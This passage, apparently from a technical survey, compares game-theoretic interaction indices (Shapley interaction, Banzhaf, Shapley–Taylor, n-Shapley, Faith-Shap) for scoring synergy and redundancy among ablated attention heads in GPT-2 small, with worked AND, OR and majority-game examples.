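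I(T) = Σ m(U) / (|U| − t + 1), over all U that contain T

The Shapley interaction index of a group is the group's own dividend, plus half the dividend of each group that contains it and has one more member, a third of the dividend of each that has two more members, and so on.

In the three-head AND game, only the triple has a nonzero dividend, and each pair gets half of it. Averaging the discrete derivative over contexts gives the same result. For heads 1 and 2, the derivative is 0 when head 3 is ablated and 1 when it is kept, so the average is 1/2. The pair's score therefore reflects an interaction that exists only when head 3 is kept.

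| | AND | OR | Head 3 with head 1 or head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend of {1,2} | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Index of {1,2} | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Index of {1,3} and of {2,3} | +1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Index of the triple | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum of the three Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of all seven scores | 7/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last game, heads 1 and 2 can replace each other, but their dividend is 0 because neither can do anything without head 3. Their Shapley interaction index is negative because its average includes the context where head 3 is working.

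Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a score of zero for a group of three or more means only that there is no simultaneous interaction among all its members on average. If heads 1 and 2 form an AND gate and head 3 contributes separately, the triple scores 0 even though two of its members interact strongly.

### Estimating the index

As with the Shapley value, researchers estimate the interaction index from samples. Fumagalli and colleagues rewrite the index as a weighted sum of the values of all coalitions. The weight of v(S) in the score of T depends only on the sizes of S, T and their overlap, so a single run of the model can contribute to the estimates for every group. They also subtract v(∅) from each measurement, which leaves the true scores unchanged and keeps a large v(∅) from adding noise.

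Larger groups remain hard to estimate. Thies and colleagues derive a bound on the variance of this kind of estimate. For groups of t ≥ 2 players, the bound grows with nᵗ⁻¹, so with 144 heads, moving from pairs to triples multiplies it by 144. One can instead fit a simpler model to v and compute the scores from that model. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) does this for networks that make predictions about graphs such as molecules. The scores are exact for the fitted model, so their accuracy for the original network depends on how well the fitted model matches it.

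### Scores that do not add up to the output

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) distinguishes efficiency for single players from efficiency across all groups. The Shapley interaction index satisfies only the first. In the three-head AND game, the single-player scores already sum to the full output of 1, while the pairs add another 3/2 and the triple adds another 1.

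Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this a serious fault. In one of their examples, each of three input features adds 1 to a model's output, and all three together add a further c. Every pair scores c/2, so the pairs total 3c/2 even though the joint effect is only c. The inflation grows with the number of players. If n players form a single AND gate, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs scores 1/(n − 1), so the scores total n/2. For a gate of 144 heads, the total would be 72 for an output of 1.

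Subtracting half of each pair score from its members' Shapley values restores the total, but it distorts the individual effects. In the three-feature example, each feature's own effect becomes 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is greater than 6, even though the feature adds 1 by itself. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its definition gives 1 − c/6.)

They also consider a majority game worth 1 when at least two of three features are present. Every pair scores 0 and the triple scores −2, which they find unintuitive because success requires just two features. Each pair scores 0 because its interaction is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, and the index averages the two.

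The large total causes trouble only if someone adds the scores up as shares of the output. The index came into use to describe how players or criteria interact, and a description does not have to divide a total. In the large AND gate, 1/(n − 1) is the probability that the context contains all the other players, so it is the correct average for each pair. The total is large because every pair's score includes part of the same dividend.

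The pair scores do add up to something else. A set U that contains head i contributes m(U)/(|U| − 1) to the score of i with each of its |U| − 1 partners in U, or m(U) altogether. Adding these contributions over all sets of two or more players that contain i gives

Σ I({i, j}) = [v(N) − v(N∖{i})] − [v({i}) − v(∅)], over all j ≠ i

A head's pair scores add up to its ablation damage minus its contribution to the empty model. If the sum is positive, synergy outweighs redundancy in those scores. A researcher can compute the sum with only four runs. Fumagalli and colleagues derive totals for groups of any size, which also depend only on nearly empty and nearly full coalitions. Their printed formula omits an alternating sign, so it would give a total of +9/2 instead of −3/2 for the pairs in the three-head OR game.

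The full set of scores also determines the dividends, and with v(∅) it determines the whole game. Grabisch and colleagues recover the dividends by weighting the scores with Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0. In the three-head AND game, the dividend of head 1 is 1/3 − 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/2) + 1/6 · 1 = 0, as it should be. However, recovering a group's dividend requires the scores of all larger groups that contain it, and calculating them is rarely practical with more than a few dozen players. Pair scores alone cannot rebuild the output if larger groups also interact.

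Several later indices do add up to the output at any chosen maximum order, but as Fumagalli and colleagues note, the scores of these indices change with the maximum order, so a pair's score can change because the researcher decided to include triples. The Shapley interaction index of a pair stays the same whatever other groups the researcher scores. This makes it well suited to testing whether two heads depend on each other, but it is unsuited to measuring what share of a logit difference comes from their joint effect.

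## The Banzhaf interaction index and other weightings of context

The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every single context the same weight. For a group T of t players in a game with n players, it is

B(T) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ) · Σ Δ_T(S)

where the sum runs over all contexts S that contain no member of T. John Banzhaf proposed the version for single players in 1965 to measure power in weighted voting, and Grabisch and colleagues credit Marc Roubens with extending it to groups in 1996. In terms of dividends, the index is

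B(T) = Σ m(U) / 2^(|U| − t), over all U that contain T

A group that contains T and one other member has weight 1/2 in both indices, so Shapley and Banzhaf pair scores always agree in a three-player game. A group with two members besides T has weight 1/3 in the Shapley index and 1/4 in the Banzhaf index, and a group with ten has weights 1/11 and 1/1,024. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small formed a single AND gate, each pair would have a Shapley score of 1/143 and a Banzhaf score of about 2 × 10⁻⁴³.

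The Banzhaf scores shrink this fast because most contexts contain about half of the players. For two heads in GPT-2 small, about 96% of contexts contain between 59 and 83 of the other 142 heads. The context with all 142 other heads gets almost no weight, unlike in the Shapley index.

Under the Banzhaf weighting, if we merge two heads into a single player, the merged player's interaction with a third head is the sum of the two heads' original interactions with it. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls this property generalized 2-efficiency. It is useful for comparing scores for heads with scores for groups of heads. In a four-head AND game, each pair has a Banzhaf score of 1/4. Merging heads 1 and 2 leaves a three-player AND game, where the merged player and head 3 score 1/2. The Shapley scores are 1/3 before merging and 1/2 after, so they lack this property.

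### A pair whose sign depends on the index

Shapley and Banzhaf scores can also differ in sign, even with only four players. Suppose heads 1 and 2 together raise a logit difference from 0 to 1, but it falls to −2.5 when heads 3 and 4 are both present too. Any coalition missing head 1 or head 2 has value 0. The only nonzero dividends are then m({1,2}) = 1 and m({1,2,3,4}) = −3.5.

The discrete derivative of heads 1 and 2 is +1 when neither of the other heads is present, +1 when only head 3 is present, +1 when only head 4 is present, and −2.5 when both are. The Banzhaf index averages these four numbers:

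B({1,2}) = (1 + 1 + 1 − 2.5) / 4 = +1/8

The Shapley index first averages the two contexts of size one, and then averages over the three sizes:

I({1,2}) = (1 + 1 − 2.5) / 3 = −1/6

The same measurements therefore make the two heads look slightly synergistic under one index and slightly redundant under the other. This happens only when the terms nearly cancel: with m({1,2}) = 1, the four-head dividend must lie between −4 and −3. Each index disagrees with the intact model over a wider range, because the pair's derivative in the intact model is negative once the four-head dividend falls below −1.

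### Banzhaf scores as Fourier coefficients

The parity coefficients F(T) that ProxySPEX uses are also called Fourier or Walsh coefficients. These coefficients and the contrast effects in a factorial experiment are all rescaled Banzhaf interaction indices.

To see this, split every coalition into a context C outside T and a subset L of T. The coalition's overlap with T is then L, so

F(T) = (1 / 2ⁿ) · Σ_C Σ_L (−1)^|L| · v(C ∪ L)

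The discrete derivative Δ_T(C) is the same inner sum with the sign (−1)^(t − |L|) in place of (−1)^|L|. The inner sum therefore equals (−1)ᵗ · Δ_T(C). There are 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ contexts, so the derivatives add up to 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ · B(T), which gives F(T) = (−1/2)ᵗ · B(T), or

B(T) = (−2)ᵗ · F(T)

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive the same relation from the dividends.

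A table in the appendix of the ProxySPEX paper converts Fourier coefficients into other indices. It gives the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F(T) for groups of every size, but this is correct only for single players. The correct factor is (−2)ᵗ, where t is the number of players in T. In the two-head AND game, F({1,2}) = (0 − 0 − 0 + 1)/4 = 1/4. Multiplying by (−2)² gives the correct score of +1, but the printed formula gives −1/2, which would make a purely synergistic pair look redundant. For triples, the printed formula gives the right sign but only a quarter of the correct magnitude. This is probably a misprint, since Butler and colleagues use (−2)ᵗ for a related index in the same table.

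Because of the alternating factor, a positive Fourier coefficient means a positive Banzhaf score for a pair but a negative one for a single player or a triple.

### The best low-order fit

Suppose a researcher approximates v with a simpler function that has a constant and a coefficient for each group of one to k players. The function's value for a coalition is the constant plus the coefficients of all groups whose members are all in the coalition. The researcher chooses the constant and coefficients that minimize the squared error over all 2ⁿ coalitions, weighted equally. Grabisch and colleagues show that the coefficient of every group of exactly k players is then its Banzhaf interaction index.

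This follows from the Fourier form. Parity functions are orthogonal, so the best fit keeps the Fourier coefficients up to order k unchanged and drops the rest. The fitted function then has the same Banzhaf scores as v for all groups of up to k players. It has no dividends above order k, so the Banzhaf score of a group of k players equals that group's dividend in the fitted function.

Tsai and colleagues call the full set of coefficients the Faith-Banzhaf index. Below the highest order, these coefficients depend on k. The three-head AND game shows how much they can change:

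| Number of heads kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best fit with single heads only | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Best fit with single heads and pairs | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

In the first fit, each head has a coefficient of +1/4. In the second, each pair has a coefficient of +1/2 and each head's own coefficient drops to −1/4. No head does any harm in this game, so the negative sign only compensates for what the pair terms add. The Banzhaf value of each head is 1/4 in both fits.

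Neither fit gives the correct value for the intact model, because the intact model is one of eight equally weighted coalitions. With 144 heads, it is one of 2¹⁴⁴. A fit can explain nearly all the variance across randomly ablated models and still give a badly wrong value for the intact model, which is the one people use.

### The multilinear extension

The dividend, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley index are all special cases of one construction, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. Keep each player i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and take the expected value of v:

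g(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) · Π pᵢ (for i in S) · Π (1 − pᵢ) (for i not in S)

This function is the multilinear extension of v. The members of a group T are all present with probability equal to the product of their pᵢ, so g is also the sum, over all groups T, of the dividend m(T) times that product.

Each pᵢ appears in g only to the first power. The derivative of g with respect to pᵢ is therefore the expected value with player i present minus the expected value with player i absent, which is the player's expected marginal contribution. Differentiating once for every member of T gives the expected discrete derivative of T. If all players have the same keep probability p, this is

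I_p(T) = Σ m(U) · p^(|U| − t), over all U that contain T

At p = 0 every other player is absent, and only the group's own dividend remains. At p = 1/2 the weights match those of the Banzhaf index. At p = 1 every other player is present, and the result is the discrete derivative in the intact model. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 replaces pᵏ with 1/(k + 1), which gives the Shapley interaction index.

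| Score of heads 1 and 2 | Formula | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-head AND | p | 0 | +1/2 | +1 | +1/2 |
| Three-head OR | p − 1 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Three-head majority | 1 − 2p | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The four-head game above | 1 − 3.5p² | +1 | +1/8 | −5/2 | −1/6 |

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, call I_p the weighted Banzhaf interaction index. They use the three-player majority game to explain why its sign can change. Two players are substitutes if the third is probably present, but need each other if it is probably absent.

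Their definition also allows each player i to have its own keep probability pᵢ. Players with pᵢ = 1 are a fixed background, like the MLPs in most of the IOI experiments. If the probabilities are unknown, averaging over each player's probability separately gives the Banzhaf index again. Averaging over a single unknown probability that all players share gives the Shapley index.

Their formulas also give the slope of a pair's score with respect to p, which is the sum of the scores, at the same p, of all triples that contain the pair. In the four-head game, the triples {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} each score −3.5p, so the score of {1,2} falls at a rate of 7p. If a pair's triple scores are all near zero over some range of p, the pair's score hardly depends on the choice of p in that range.

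### Choosing p for images and captions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, treat p as a setting the researcher can choose. They study CLIP and SigLIP-2, models that score how well a caption matches an image. The players are image patches and text tokens, and v is the similarity score after masking. They keep each player with probability p and fit a function with terms for single players and pairs to the resulting scores.

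Their main argument for a high p is that a heavily masked input is unlike anything the model was trained on. With most patches gone, the image becomes unrecognizable, and a caption with few words left becomes ambiguous. Masking the image and the caption independently also saves computation, because they can encode each masked version once and then compare every image version with every caption version. This made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster.

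They tested p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on CLIP. The fit with p = 0.7 was better at finding important tokens when up to half of the input was missing, and the fit with p = 0.3 was better when more was missing. We should expect this, since each fit did best on the kind of input it was fitted to.

A second test depends less on p. The researchers combined four pictures into one image and wrote captions naming objects in them. They measured the share of total interaction strength with the right sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative between a word and the other pictures. With four objects, the share was 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85 for the three values of p, and 0.86 for Shapley interactions. Banzhaf values for single tokens reached only 0.35. Including interactions mattered far more than the choice of p, and Shapley weighting did at least as well as any of the three values.

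Thies and colleagues later estimated order-2 Faith-Banzhaf scores for CLIP using 1,000 to 100,000 model calls per input. Fitting decision trees and extracting the scores from them gave better explanations than fitting the pair terms directly.

### Which p suits a network?

The argument about unfamiliar inputs also applies to ablated heads. At p = 1/2, about half of GPT-2 small's heads are ablated in an average context, and the remaining heads receive inputs that they rarely or never received in training. If a task requires at least three quarters of the heads, fewer than one random context in a hundred million includes enough of them, so the Banzhaf index would be close to zero for almost any pair. At p = 0.95, about seven heads are missing on average. A value of p close to 1 is therefore the better default for studying how the working model operates.

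However, setting p = 1 can miss redundancy, as it does in the three-head OR game. If the three name movers and eight backups of the IOI circuit were perfect substitutes, the score of any two of them would be −(1 − p)⁹. Its magnitude is one billionth at p = 0.9 and only 1/512 at p = 1/2. The Shapley score would be −1/10, because the Shapley index gives more weight to contexts where nearly all the substitutes are missing.

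Giving heads separate keep probabilities solves much of this problem. A researcher who suspects that some heads are substitutes can use a low p for those heads alone and leave the rest of the network intact. With p = 0.2 for the eleven heads and the other 133 intact, the pair score would be about −0.13. Butler and colleagues do something similar when they ablate heads in only three layers of a Llama model at a time. However, the researcher has to choose the candidate heads in advance.

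A high p also makes it harder to score many pairs from the same runs. At p = 0.9, both members of a pair are missing in only 1% of runs, and each of those runs gets a weight of 100 in Marichal and Mathonet's formula. Random measurement error contributes nearly eight times as much variance to a pair score as at p = 1/2. For a single pair, the researcher can avoid this by drawing random contexts and measuring all four combinations of the two heads in each, but those runs are less useful for scoring other pairs.

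Analysts don't have to choose a single value of p. In a game with n players, a pair's score is a polynomial in p of degree at most n − 2, and Heidari and Rabusseau use this kind of polynomial to recover exact Shapley values from a fitted model. With direct measurements on a network, estimates at a few values such as 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 would show most changes of sign. In the four-head game, the pair's score crosses zero at p ≈ 0.53, so it is positive at 0.5 and negative at 0.7, 0.9 and 1.

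## Indices that add up to the total effect

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices show whether players depend on each other, but their scores do not divide up the model's output. A researcher who wants to know how much of a logit difference comes from single heads and how much from pairs needs scores that add up to v(N) − v(∅). The Harsanyi dividends add up to this total, but only when every group is included. Three newer indices add up to the same total while scoring only groups of up to k players, where k is a maximum order chosen by the researcher.

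Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that all three have the same form:

score(T) = m(T) + Σ w(t, u) · m(U), over all U that contain T and have u > k players

A group's score is its own dividend plus a share of the dividends of groups too large to get a score. The indices differ only in the weights w. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) likewise describes interaction methods in general as policies for distributing the joint effects of larger groups. If v has no dividends above order k, all three indices equal the dividends. This is always true when k = n, because no larger groups exist.

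### Shapley–Taylor

The Shapley–Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, gives every group of fewer than k players its dividend and nothing else. For a group of exactly k players, it averages discrete derivatives. Put all players in random order, and let the context be everyone who comes before the first member of T. The average is then

ST(T) = (k / n) · Σ Δ_T(S) / C(n − 1, s)

where s is the number of players in the context S. At k = 1 this is the Shapley value.

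The Shapley interaction index also uses a random order, but it first merges the members of T into one player. In the Shapley–Taylor index, the members keep separate places in the order, so the first of them tends to come early and the context tends to be small. For a pair among 144 heads, the Shapley–Taylor index gives the empty context a weight of 1.4% and the context with all 142 other heads a weight of about 0.01%.

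The second half of the name refers to a Taylor expansion. Let G(p) be the multilinear extension of v with the same keep probability p for every player, which equals the sum of m(U) · pᵘ over all groups U. In the expansion around p = 0, the terms below order k are the dividends of the groups with fewer than k players. The gap between these terms and G(1) = v(N) is the remainder, which splits into one part for each group of k players:

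ST(T) = ∫ k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · I_p(T) dp, for p from 0 to 1

Here I_p(T) is the weighted Banzhaf interaction index. For pairs, the weight is 2(1 − p), which is largest for the fully ablated model and zero for the intact model.

Dhamdhere and colleagues characterize the index with linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom, efficiency and an axiom of their own, interaction distribution. This last axiom requires that, in the unanimity game on a group U, every smaller group inside U with fewer than k players scores zero. The formula follows from these axioms. In a unanimity game, any group that includes a player outside U scores zero by the dummy axiom. If U has fewer than k players, only U itself can have a nonzero score, so efficiency gives it the full value of 1. If U has u players and u is at least k, only its subgroups of exactly k players can have nonzero scores, and by symmetry and efficiency each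 gets 1/C(u, k). Linearity extends the result to every other game.

### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg start from the Shapley interaction index and correct its total. They call the result n-Shapley values, where n is their symbol for the maximum order. Other researchers call the same index k-SII. A group of exactly k players keeps its Shapley interaction score. A smaller group's score is

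NS(T) = Σ bⱼ · [sum of I(T ∪ K) over all K outside T with j players], for j from 0 to k − t

where bⱼ are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. At k = 2 the pair scores stay as they are, and a single player's score is

NS({i}) = φ(i) − ½ · Σ I({i, j}), over all j ≠ i

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticized this subtraction for distorting individual effects. Fumagalli and colleagues note that only one recursive correction of this kind makes the Shapley interaction index efficient.

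To see why the scores add up, suppose they do so at maximum order k − 1 and add the groups of k players. The score I(U) of each new group enters the total once for U itself, and once for each smaller nonempty group inside U, multiplied by a Bernoulli number. The total changes by

I(U) · [C(k, 0)b₀ + C(k, 1)b₁ + … + C(k, k − 1)bₖ₋₁]

The Bernoulli numbers are defined so that this bracket is zero for every k ≥ 2. For triples, it is 1 − 3/2 + 1/2 = 0. At k = n, the formula becomes the one Grabisch and colleagues use to recover the dividends from Shapley interaction scores.

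The paper also writes the scores as weighted sums of dividends, but the printed weights use the wrong binomial coefficient. For a single head in a four-head AND game at k = 2, the printed formula gives 1/12, while the definition gives −1/4.

Raising k also makes the scores harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested functions with a single interaction of known order, averaging each value v(S) over a sample of up to a million inputs. With too few inputs, false effects appeared at lower orders. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could detect a seven-way interaction without being able to estimate it precisely.

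### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues obtain Faith-Shap from the same least-squares fit as Faith-Banzhaf, but they replace the equal weights with the Shapley kernel:

weight(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], for 1 ≤ s ≤ n − 1

The fit must also be exact for the empty coalition and for N. Exactness at these two points is what makes the index efficient. Summed over all coalitions of one size, the kernel's weight is largest for coalitions with one player present or one player missing. At k = 1 the solution is the Shapley value. For larger k it is

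FS(T) = m(T) + (−1)ᵏ⁻ᵗ · t/(k + t) · C(k, t) · Σ [C(u − 1, k) / C(u + k − 1, k + t)] · m(U)

with the sum over all U that contain T and have more than k players. For a group of exactly k players, this is again an average of I_p(T) over keep probabilities. At k = 2 the weight is 6p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and highest at p = 1/2.

Because Faith-Shap's scores come from a regression, researchers can estimate them all together from one sample of coalitions. On 15-word movie reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 model runs to get the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001 with Faith-Shap, compared with 2,781 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. Part of the gap comes from the estimators, because they fitted Faith-Shap with a penalty that favours sparse scores and estimated the other two by sampling orderings. The Shapley interaction index also has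 a regression form, but *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) solves a separate regression for each order because a single regression does not converge to the right scores.

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes exact Faith-Shap scores for 20 players in under 10 seconds. It speeds up only the arithmetic, so the researcher still has to run the model on all 2²⁰ coalitions, about a million.

### Four heads in AND and in OR

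In three-player games, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values coincide at k = 2, so four heads are the smallest useful test. A pair of heads can then have zero, one or two other heads as context. Each index gives these context sizes a different total weight:

| Weight on context size | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Shapley interaction, n-Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
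| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In the AND game, a pair's discrete derivative is +1 when both other heads are present and 0 otherwise, so the pair's score is the weight in the last column. In the OR game, the derivative is −1 when both other heads are absent and 0 otherwise, so the score is minus the weight in the first column.

| Index at k = 2 | AND: pair | AND: single | AND: total | OR: pair | OR: single | OR: total |
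|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3 | −1/3 | 1/4 | −1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 | −1/4 | 1/8 | −1 |
| n-Shapley | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | −1/5 | 1 | −3/10 | 7/10 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Each total adds the values for four singles and six pairs. For example, the total for Faith-Shap in the AND game is 4 · (−1/5) + 6 · 3/10 = −4/5 + 9/5 = 1. Only the last three indices give the correct total of 1 in both games.

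Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that, at k = 2, a player's single score plus half the sum of its pair scores equals its Shapley value for all three efficient indices. In the OR game, Faith-Shap gives 7/10 − ½ · 9/10 = 1/4, and Shapley–Taylor gives 1 − ½ · 3/2 = 1/4. The three indices therefore give each head the same total credit but divide it differently between the head alone and its pairs. The same paper extends this division with directional scores.

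### Negative scores for harmless heads

In the AND game, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap give each head a negative score, although no head ever lowers the output. As with Faith-Banzhaf, the negative sign only offsets the pair scores, as the predicted values for smaller coalitions show:

| Heads kept in the AND game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n-Shapley | 0 | −1/4 | −1/6 | 1/4 | 1 |
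| Faith-Shap | 0 | −1/5 | −1/10 | 3/10 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

A coalition of three heads has a true value of 0, but under Faith-Shap its three pairs contribute 9/10. The negative scores for single heads lower the prediction to 3/10.

The squared prediction error, weighted by the Shapley kernel, is 0.138 for Faith-Shap, 0.146 for n-Shapley and 0.271 for Shapley–Taylor. Faith-Shap has the lowest error by construction, but its advantage over n-Shapley is small here.

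The three indices behave very differently in large groups. At k = 2, a dividend m(U) of a group with u ≥ 3 players contributes these shares:

| | To each pair in U | To each single in U |
|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley | 1/(u − 1) | 1/u − 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 6/[u(u + 1)] | −2(u − 2)/[u(u + 1)] |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2/[u(u − 1)] | 0 |

If 144 heads form a single AND gate, the n-Shapley pair scores add up to 72 and the single-head scores to −71. The pair scores are still inflated, as Dhamdhere and colleagues found for the Shapley interaction index, but the negative single-head scores cancel nearly all of the excess. Faith-Shap's pair scores add up to 2.96 and its single-head scores to −1.96, while the Shapley–Taylor sums are 1 and 0. Efficiency guarantees that all the scores together add up to the total effect, but the sum for pairs or for single heads can still be far larger in magnitude than that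 total.

The choice of index matters less when the dividends of larger groups are small. For the three partly redundant heads that each succeed half the time, every pair has an interaction of −0.19 under both n-Shapley and Faith-Shap, and −0.21 under Shapley–Taylor.

### Why Shapley–Taylor treats AND and OR differently

An OR game is an AND game with "kept" and "ablated" exchanged. This exchange flips the sign of the Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap pair scores but leaves their magnitude unchanged. Shapley–Taylor gives 1/6 for AND and −1/2 for OR, which makes redundancy look three times as strong as synergy.

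The imbalance arises because the index computes lower-order scores relative to the empty coalition. A single head's score at k = 2 is v({i}) − v(∅), which is 0 in the AND game and 1 in the OR game. The four heads' scores in the OR game therefore sum to 4, but the output is only 1, so the six pair scores must sum to −3.

A researcher could just as well anchor the index at the intact model by applying it to ablation damages. The two games would then swap scores, so each head in the AND game would score 1 and each pair −1/2, with the negative sign now indicating synergy. Published Shapley–Taylor scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researcher anchored the index at the intact model.

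### A pair's sign can depend on the maximum order

In the four-head AND game, the score of a pair changes as k increases:

| Pair score in the AND game | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | −1/5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 3, each of the four triples scores 1/2 under n-Shapley and Faith-Shap. These scores add up to twice the output, and the pair scores turn negative to offset the excess. The same two heads in the same game therefore look synergistic in an analysis that stops at pairs and redundant in one that includes triples.

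Under all three indices, scores at the maximum order k are averages of discrete derivatives, with positive weights that sum to 1. Below the maximum order, this is true only of Shapley–Taylor, whose scores there are discrete derivatives in the empty context. The sign of an n-Shapley or Faith-Shap pair score can therefore be safely read as synergy or redundancy only when k = 2.

### The dispute over axioms

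For single players, only the Shapley value satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. For k ≥ 2, many indices satisfy all four, and researchers disagree about which further axioms to add.

Dhamdhere and colleagues want each lower-order score to contain only interactions of its own size, so the scores at the maximum order, k, have to include all larger interactions. They accept this and point out that a higher k reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer.

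Tsai and colleagues reply that the interaction distribution axiom favours the maximum order too much and leaves the lower orders uninformative. On movie reviews, a word's Shapley–Taylor score at k = 2 is the difference between the model's output on a one-word review and on an empty one. They found that the main indices identified similar word pairs, such as "Never forgot", so on real text the indices differed mostly in their scores for single words.

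Tsai and colleagues also describe a task for 11 people. One person alone produces nothing, but a team of s ≥ 2 people produces s units, minus 0.1 for every pair in the team, because some pairs don't cooperate. They expect a score of about 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair.

| Index at k = 2 | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | +0.1 |
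| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 |

The example is less decisive than it looks, because the first two people do have a strong synergy. Neither can produce anything alone, and together they produce 1.9. The Shapley–Taylor scores are positive because the index gives small contexts the most weight. The second example, about a family that builds wind turbines, also has a smooth trend with one exception, at coalitions of a single player. Any index that gives little weight to the smallest coalitions will look better on such games. Whether that low weight is desirable depends on whether the exception is a real part of the behaviour or an artifact.

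Shapley–Taylor describes a three-player majority game, where any two players are enough to win, better than Faith-Shap does. Faith-Shap at k = 2 gives every pair a score of 0, the same result that Dhamdhere and colleagues objected to in the Shapley interaction index. Each player gets 1/3, so the best fit under the Shapley kernel describes a majority vote as three independent contributions. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each player 0, which reflects the fact that no player can win alone.

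Tsai and colleagues also object to the recursive axiom, which the n-Shapley values rely on, for much the same reason as Fujimoto and colleagues. But Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor fail the partnership condition, which can replace that axiom. If we merge two heads of the four-head AND game, the merged head is one of three necessary players and has a Shapley value of 1/3. The n-Shapley score for the pair is also 1/3, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and Shapley–Taylor gives 1/6.

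An index's faithfulness depends on how the researcher weights the coalitions. Kim and Lee call Faith-Shap the principled choice when fidelity to the model matters, but they go too far in also calling it the only faithful index. Tsai and colleagues prove that, with finite weights, the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms still allow a family of fits with two free parameters. This family includes Faith-Banzhaf, which is just as faithful when all coalitions have equal weight. Adding the efficiency axiom selects the Shapley kernel.

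Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that no method satisfies every axiom in the literature and that the choice should depend on the goal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly argue that asking which attribution is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is right mathematically, but in ablation experiments there are practical reasons to prefer one index over another. The fully ablated model is usually the least trustworthy measurement, and Shapley–Taylor at k = 2 uses it to compute every single-component score. Faith-Shap is the better default for dividing a logit difference among heads and pairs, as long as nobody reads its single-head scores as the effect of a head on its own. Choosing different axioms does not help with games such as a three-way XOR, where the objection is to using a single number per group at all.

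## Functional ANOVA and factorial experiments on components

Statisticians arrived at many of the same quantities without game theory. In a factorial experiment, which Ronald Fisher developed for crop trials, the researcher varies several factors at once and measures every combination. An ablation study has this structure if each head is a factor with two levels, kept and ablated. The full design for n heads takes 2ⁿ runs, one for each coalition.

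A factor can also be a group of heads. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, split the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the remaining 118, then measured all four combinations of ablating or keeping each group on the IOI task. They ablated heads by substituting activations from a prompt in which no name repeats, and averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. The table gives the change in logit difference from the intact model.

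| | Other heads kept | Other heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit kept | 0 | −1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | −4.75 | −3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This was true of the average and of 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

### Two codings of one table

To analyse such a table, we can fit the equation

v = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂

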